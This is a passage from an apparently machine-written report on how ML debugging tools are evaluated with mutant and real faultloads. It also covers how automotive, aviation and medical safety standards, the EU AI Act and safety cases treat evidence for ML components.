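Every tool did worse on the real programs than on the mutants, and DEFault's score for naming faults fell by 29 percentage points. DEFault had been trained on other mutants, probably of the same 60 programs, so the mutant test was close to its training. The tools ranked in the same order on both faultloads, for recognising faults as well as for naming them. In this case, the mutant scores were a good guide to which tool was better, but they overstated how well the tools would do on real bugs.

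The scoring on real programs was lenient in two ways. A tool got full credit for naming one fault correctly, even if the program had several. And if all 52 programs were faulty, as the description suggests, a tool that called every program faulty would have recognised 100% of them. That may explain why UMLAUT recognised 91% but named a fault correctly in only 27%, since it gives its softmax warning for almost every program. DEFault correctly named a fault in six more of the 52 programs than DeepFD did, a difference that could be chance unless the two tools succeeded on mostly the same programs.

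Rankings do change in other published results. Wardat and colleagues tested DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT on two sets of faulty programs. DeepDiagnosis recognised 87% of the first set and 68% of the second, while UMLAUT recognised 49% and 35%. In the outside comparison, UMLAUT had slightly higher recall, at 0.21 against 0.15 for DeepDiagnosis. UMLAUT leads there only because it found two faults that DeepDiagnosis missed, a learning rate in a news classifier and one in a real program. The evidence that DeepDiagnosis lost its large lead is therefore stronger than the evidence for UMLAUT's small one. Part of the change comes from the difference in measures, because recognising that a program is faulty is easier than naming the fault.

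### Tools tuned to their own tests

The developers of most of these tools tested them on faults they had assembled themselves, which raises the same doubt as defect4ML's overlap with NeuraLint and DeepLocalize. NeuraLint's developers reported that it found 71% of the faults in their 34 programs, and DeepFD's developers reported 42% for their 58. The order reversed in the outside comparison, where NeuraLint's recall was 0.22 and DeepFD's was 0.31. Different definitions of success explain some of the drop in both tools' scores, and the rest may be because the tools closely fit examples their developers already knew.

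In the developers' defense, few collections of ML bugs existed, and they published their sets for others to check. Designing DeepFD around the most common faults in its collection was sensible, but it means the same collection can't be used to measure how well the tool handles faults in general. Even the outside comparison took its real faults from DeepFD's set, because Humbatova and colleagues knew of no other source of reliably reproducible ones. AIFaultBench now contains hundreds of reproduced bugs that are newer than all of these tools, although many are crashes or ordinary coding errors that their developers don't claim the tools can find.

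### Bugs a language model may have seen before

Language models raise a similar problem on a larger scale. The nine real faults come from public Stack Overflow posts that include the answers, and GPT-4 may well have been trained on them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the artificial faults cannot have been in the training data, and GPT-4 found all 13 of those.

That reply is only partly convincing. DeepCrime's developers published its mutants along with the tool, so even those may have been in the training data. More importantly, each mutant differs by one setting from a working program for a very popular task. A model that has seen thousands of digit classifiers can spot an unusual setting without working out what it does. This skill would help many developers, but it may not carry over to an unusual network in a medical device. Memory alone does not explain the results,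 though, because GPT-4's average recall was only 0.10 and 0.20 on two of the public Stack Overflow programs.

Careful screening can remove some kinds of leak. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) started with 501 bugs from BugsInPy, a public collection that includes bugs in Keras, and kept 75. It excluded six because the report given to the agent contained a line of the fix, and ten because the researchers had already used or inspected them while developing the experiment. Most of the others were excluded for practical reasons, such as compiled code or the lack of a linked public report. But this kind of screening cannot remove what a model learned in training from BugsInPy, which has been public for years.

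A private faultload avoids that problem. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) includes 50 game levels that are not on the internet, each with 19 to 27 injected bugs. Automatic tests check whether the repaired game behaves correctly. Researchers could build an ML version by injecting faults into unpublished networks trained on private data. However, its faults would be artificial, and outsiders would have to trust the owners, because publishing the set would remove the benefit of keeping it private.

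The other option is to use bugs reported after a model's training data end. AIFaultBench has reports up to July 2026, so it can supply some for many current models. But these bugs stop being new once the next generation of models trains on them, so someone has to keep collecting more. New bugs also make a test harder for reasons that have little to do with debugging skill. For example, several of RepGen's failures involved library functions that appeared after its language model's training data ended.

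### From better scores to fewer failures

None of these studies measured whether systems fail less often in use when their developers have a better debugging tool. Trials with people come closest, and there are very few of them. In UMLAUT's trial, 15 participants worked on six artificial bugs in two programs, and RepGen's trial measured success and speed in reproducing bugs. Neither trial tracked how repaired programs performed in service.

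The link may not be strong. Nearly all the faults in these comparisons make a model visibly bad, like the crash classifier that was right 32% of the time. A developer would know that such a model has a problem and would not release it, so a debugging tool mainly saves her time. She may spend that time on further testing, which would improve safety indirectly. These studies hardly tested the tools on the subtler faults that are more likely to reach users. Kim and colleagues removed mutants whose performance was close to the original's, because those mutants might be too hard to repair.

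A direct test would assign tools to development teams at random and count failures after release. Serious failures are probably too rare for this to be practical. A cheaper study could take faults that did reach users, restore the software as it stood just before release, and check whether each tool would have raised an alarm. Only the companies have the records needed for such a study.

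## What safety standards and safety cases accept as evidence

Depending on the industry and country, regulators or companies have to decide whether a system is safe enough long before anyone can count its failures in service. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In the European Union, an authority has to approve each type of car before it goes on sale. The FDA authorises medical devices, and aviation regulators certify aircraft and their equipment. Much of the evidence follows technical standards written by committees of engineers. These standards are voluntary, but carmakers often require them in contracts with suppliers.

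### Malfunctions and integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales: severity (S1 to S3); exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (E1 to E4); and controllability, or how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard gives the result as a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

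SMIRK's ghost braking could kill (S3) and could happen on any drive (E4), and the driver could not counteract it (C3), so it would be rated ASIL D. Missing a pedestrian is just as severe, but pedestrians step out less often (E3) and the driver can still brake (C2), so it would be rated ASIL B. These ratings are illustrative, and assessors could reasonably choose others.

According to Salako and Muhammad, the safety integrity level determines how rigorous development and checking must be and how independent the checkers must be. For software, the evidence consists of written safety requirements and tests of individual units and the integrated program. ISO 26262 sets a target failure rate for random hardware faults but not for software. At ASIL D, these hardware faults must cause fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

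No test lasts long enough to show that directly. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and from diagnostic coverage, the share of a hardware part's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. It is the coverage factor, weighted by how often each fault occurs:

DC = (λ₁c₁ + … + λₙcₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ),

where λᵢ is the rate of faults of type i and cᵢ is the share of them that the mechanism handles. At ASIL D, at least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware has to be either harmless or covered in this way. Fault injection is one way to check the cᵢ. ISO 26262 recommends it for hardware, software and complete systems, more strongly at the higher levels.

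The evidence that safety standards accept for software fits ML badly. Engineers usually measure how much of the code their tests execute, and a neural network can execute nearly every line of its code while processing a single photograph. That test would look thorough but show almost nothing about which pedestrians the network misses.

### Insufficiencies and AI

ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed and are still dangerous. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun, that lead to hazardous behaviour. They reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. They stop when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which they must set and justify themselves.

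ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It also covers some systems that fall outside ISO 21448 because they don't need awareness of their surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than a full international standard, and ISO listed it for revision in February 2026.

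Its clauses cover an ML component from its safety requirements through data, testing and safety analysis to its use on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies these clauses to a driving function. It lists functional insufficiencies found during operation among the sources of new safety requirements, so a failure in the field should change the requirements for the next version.

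An AI-based system also contains ordinary code. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a conventional program that prepares the input stays under ISO 26262 even if it is part of an AI system. For SMIRK's pedestrian detector, the three documents cover different parts of the work, roughly as follows.

| What goes wrong | Kind of fault | Main document | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
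| A particle flips a bit in the memory that stores the weights | Hardware fault | ISO 26262 | Failure rates of parts, fault injection |
| Hand-written code crops the camera image wrongly | Program fault | ISO 26262 | Reviews, unit tests |
| The label script puts a box's corner where its centre should be | Program fault that causes data faults | ISO/PAS 8800 | Tool qualification, checks of sample labels |
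| A pedestrian in a training image has no label | Data fault | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety analysis of the dataset |
| The camera breaks and sends blank images | Hardware fault that causes an input fault | ISO 26262 | Fault injection |
| A low sun blinds a working camera | Input fault | ISO 21448 | Tests in difficult conditions |
| The detector misses a person sitting on the road | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 | Scenario tests, field data |

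The hardest step, which comes before any of this evidence, is translating the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, and argues that it has not been for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and hand back control on request. To get from a tolerable number of deaths to SMIRK's 93% accuracy within 80 metres, an engineer would need to know how often pedestrians step into the road, how often the driver would brake anyway, and whether misses cluster in consecutive images.

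### Aviation, medicine and general functional safety

EASA's first proposed rules contain general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August.

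A joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that contains ML. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting material to follow in mid-2027. A manufacturer that wants to certify an ML component today therefore has to agree with the regulator on much of the evidence case by case.

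In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. Separate guidance lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes to a model, along with the tests each change must pass. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade the reviewers some other way.

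ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the general document on functional safety and AI, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists it among the published reports. It classifies a use of AI by the task the AI performs and by how far existing safety standards can apply to the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I, developers need additional measures for Class II, and no known measures are enough for Class III. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but the committee has since started on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would contain them.

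### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no numerical levels. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider who follows them will be presumed to conform to the law.

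Those standards are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that stops a saw when a hand comes near would qualify, but one that only speeds up production would not.

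Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves mainly to their own sectoral laws, but it still influences them. For example, EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. Industrial machines are now also left mainly to their own sectoral law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, but those standards are late.

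### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case uses an argument to connect a crash record, a test score and a fault-injection result. None of the documents discussed in this section combines the three into a single number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the detector meets its accuracy requirement on rural roads in daylight". Evidence is a set of facts, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

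Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. The last column of the table shows where each kind of evidence would be most useful.

| AMLAS stage | Work on the pedestrian detector | Evidence |
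|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out how the detector could contribute to a missed pedestrian or ghost braking | Hazard analysis, field data on accidents |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn those hazards into measurable limits on errors | Field data on how often each situation occurs |
| 3. Data | Show that images and labels suit the requirements | Label checks, qualification of the label script |
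| 4. Model learning | Justify the type of network and its settings | Development tests, qualification of training tools |
| 5. Verification | Test the finished model on images kept from its developers | Statistical testing, corrupted images, qualification of test tools |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the car with its monitor | Fault injection into the whole system, field data |

Hodge and colleagues describe a very similar sequence. The testers in the fifth stage must be independent of the developers, and a model that fails goes back for more data or revised requirements. After deployment, the company keeps checking whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and needs a plan for when one doesn't. For instance, if cars using SMIRK began to meet pedestrians at dusk, the daylight tests would no longer support the claim.

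Developers can also collect field data before launch. Herd and colleagues describe shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real car and records its outputs but does not control the car. Developers of a new detector could compare its outputs with what was on the road, without putting anyone at risk. They would learn less about the complete system, because the detector's mistakes would not change how the car moved.

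Suppose that testers measure 94% accuracy within 80 metres, just above the requirement. This result supports the claim only if four conditions hold, and a larger test set won't compensate if one of them fails. Qualification of the label script helps show that the test labels are right, and field data help show that the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive. Showing that the car runs the tested version requires careful version records. Hardware failure rates and fault injection support the assumption that the car's chip calculates correctly.

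A reviewer might object that one bug in the label script could have corrupted both the training and test labels. In Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad mention, such a doubt is called a defeater, and the safety case must address it openly. SMIRK's developers could answer it by having someone draw boxes by hand on a sample of the images, but not by rerunning the original tests, because those rely on the labels in doubt.

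Much of a safety assessment still depends on judgement. According to Herd and colleagues, industry usually has no complete statistical evidence for a whole system, and nobody requires it. Safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. This is a sensible response to the limits of testing, but it means two competent reviewers can disagree about the same safety case.

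### A 2026 proposal for AI systems

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which newer AI systems often lack. An agent's owner may depend on a language model that another company can change without notice. The owner then cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes.

They propose standard types of claim, argument and evidence, with templates for combining them. For example, a comparative argument shows that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Waymo argues this way from its crash record. Their seven families of evidence include empirical tests, formal methods and operational data. They also outline software for building safety cases, a validator for regulators or accredited assessors, and a registry that stores approved versions so that auditors can trace changes.

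A registry would improve on the present situation, in which outsiders rarely see a company's argument. But the case study is about a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it doesn't show how the templates would work where a wrong output can kill someone. The argument against traditional methods is also weaker for a detector like SMIRK's, whose weights stay fixed after training and whose developers can define a correct answer for nearly every image.

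### Is there a required faultload?

Neither ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) nor ISO 21448 (2022) names a shared ML faultload benchmark. Both were written before any collection of ML bugs had become established. The scope, introduction and clause headings of ISO/PAS 8800 don't name one either. One reason, according to the introduction, is that ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document instead gives principles for a "project-specific assurance argument".

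The AI Act comes closest to requiring faultload benchmarks. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It doesn't require providers to use any particular benchmark or specify that a benchmark must contain faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) offers a legal analysis intended partly to guide the development of these benchmarks and methods.

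ISO 26262 includes something similar for hardware, an annex that lists typical faults in parts such as memories, processors and sensors, and the diagnostic coverage that common safety mechanisms can usually achieve. The annex gives companies and assessors a shared starting point, but it has no workload, procedure or scoring rules, so it is not a benchmark.

### Where a shared faultload could serve

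Tool qualification is the most natural use for a faultload benchmark. ISO 26262 requires developers to consider whether a software tool's mistake could introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected, and how likely they are to notice the mistake. If a wrong result could matter and nothing else would catch it, they have to justify their confidence in the tool. One accepted way is to validate the tool by testing it against written requirements for the job it will do.

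Suppose a team wants to skip some code reviews because a tool checks its training programs for arrays of the wrong shape. The team could validate the tool on a shared set of such bugs, such as the 14 in defect4ML's category for tensors and inputs. Even if the tool found all 14, and they were a fair sample of the team's own mistakes, its miss rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence, the tool would have to find about 60 different bugs without a miss. The validation would also apply only to the version of the tool that the team tested.

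Another difficulty is that the debugging tools that did best in the previous section rely on language models. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in tools, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. A developer can still use such a tool to find bugs and then check each one, but relying on it to show that no bugs remain would be much harder to justify.

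A shared faultload could also help to justify a diagnostic-coverage figure, if the company supplies the fault rates. For example, a checking mechanism might detect 99.9% of memory faults and 60% of processor faults. On a chip where memory accounts for 80% of the failure rate and the processor for the rest, its coverage is 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 60%, or 91.9%. On a chip where each accounts for half, its coverage is about 80%. A benchmark can measure the two detection rates once for many users, provided that their hardware fails in similar ways, but it can't supply the share of each chip's failure rate that comes from memory or the processor.

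Yang and Wang propose using their runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and argue that it provides the necessary diagnostic coverage. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures in their simulator, or 94%, but the 95% interval runs from 79% to 99%. A bigger problem is that ISO 26262 defines diagnostic coverage for hardware failures, while the simulated failures came from rain, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, which belong under ISO 21448. The monitor may well be useful evidence in a safety case, but a developer could not simply put 94% into the hardware calculation.

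### Shared or specific evidence

The main argument for standard benchmarks is that a company choosing its own faults can leave out, even unintentionally, those its system handles badly. An assessor also cannot easily compare the robustness of systems whose safety cases use different faultloads. Lee and colleagues report the same difficulty with terminology, since teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim". A shared set of faults would also spare small companies the cost of building their own.

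Car safety has a precedent in Euro NCAP, an independent programme that tests emergency braking with standard pedestrian dummies and publishes the scores. The scores let buyers compare cars and give makers a strong reason to improve them. But makers can also tune their cars to the published tests, and a good score does not show that a car will stop for someone sitting on the road.

That last limitation is central to the opposing view, that evidence must be specific to the system and its conditions of use. Hodge and colleagues point out that every safety claim depends on the operating conditions defined for it. SMIRK's claims concern a rural road in clear daylight, so good results in snow would do little to support them, and a benchmark without low sun would omit a hazard that such a road has. Which faults matter also depends on the design. A car with radar and a camera can tolerate a blinded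 camera that would disable a camera-only car.

The opposing view is stronger for claims about a particular car, because no outside body knows that car's fault rates or operational profile. Claims about a debugging tool or a checksum are different, because many companies use the same ones and could share test results. Even for a whole car, an assessor could ask the company to run a public faultload first, explain every fault it considers irrelevant, and then add faults of its own. The company would still have to justify the weights, but it could no longer leave out an awkward fault unnoticed.
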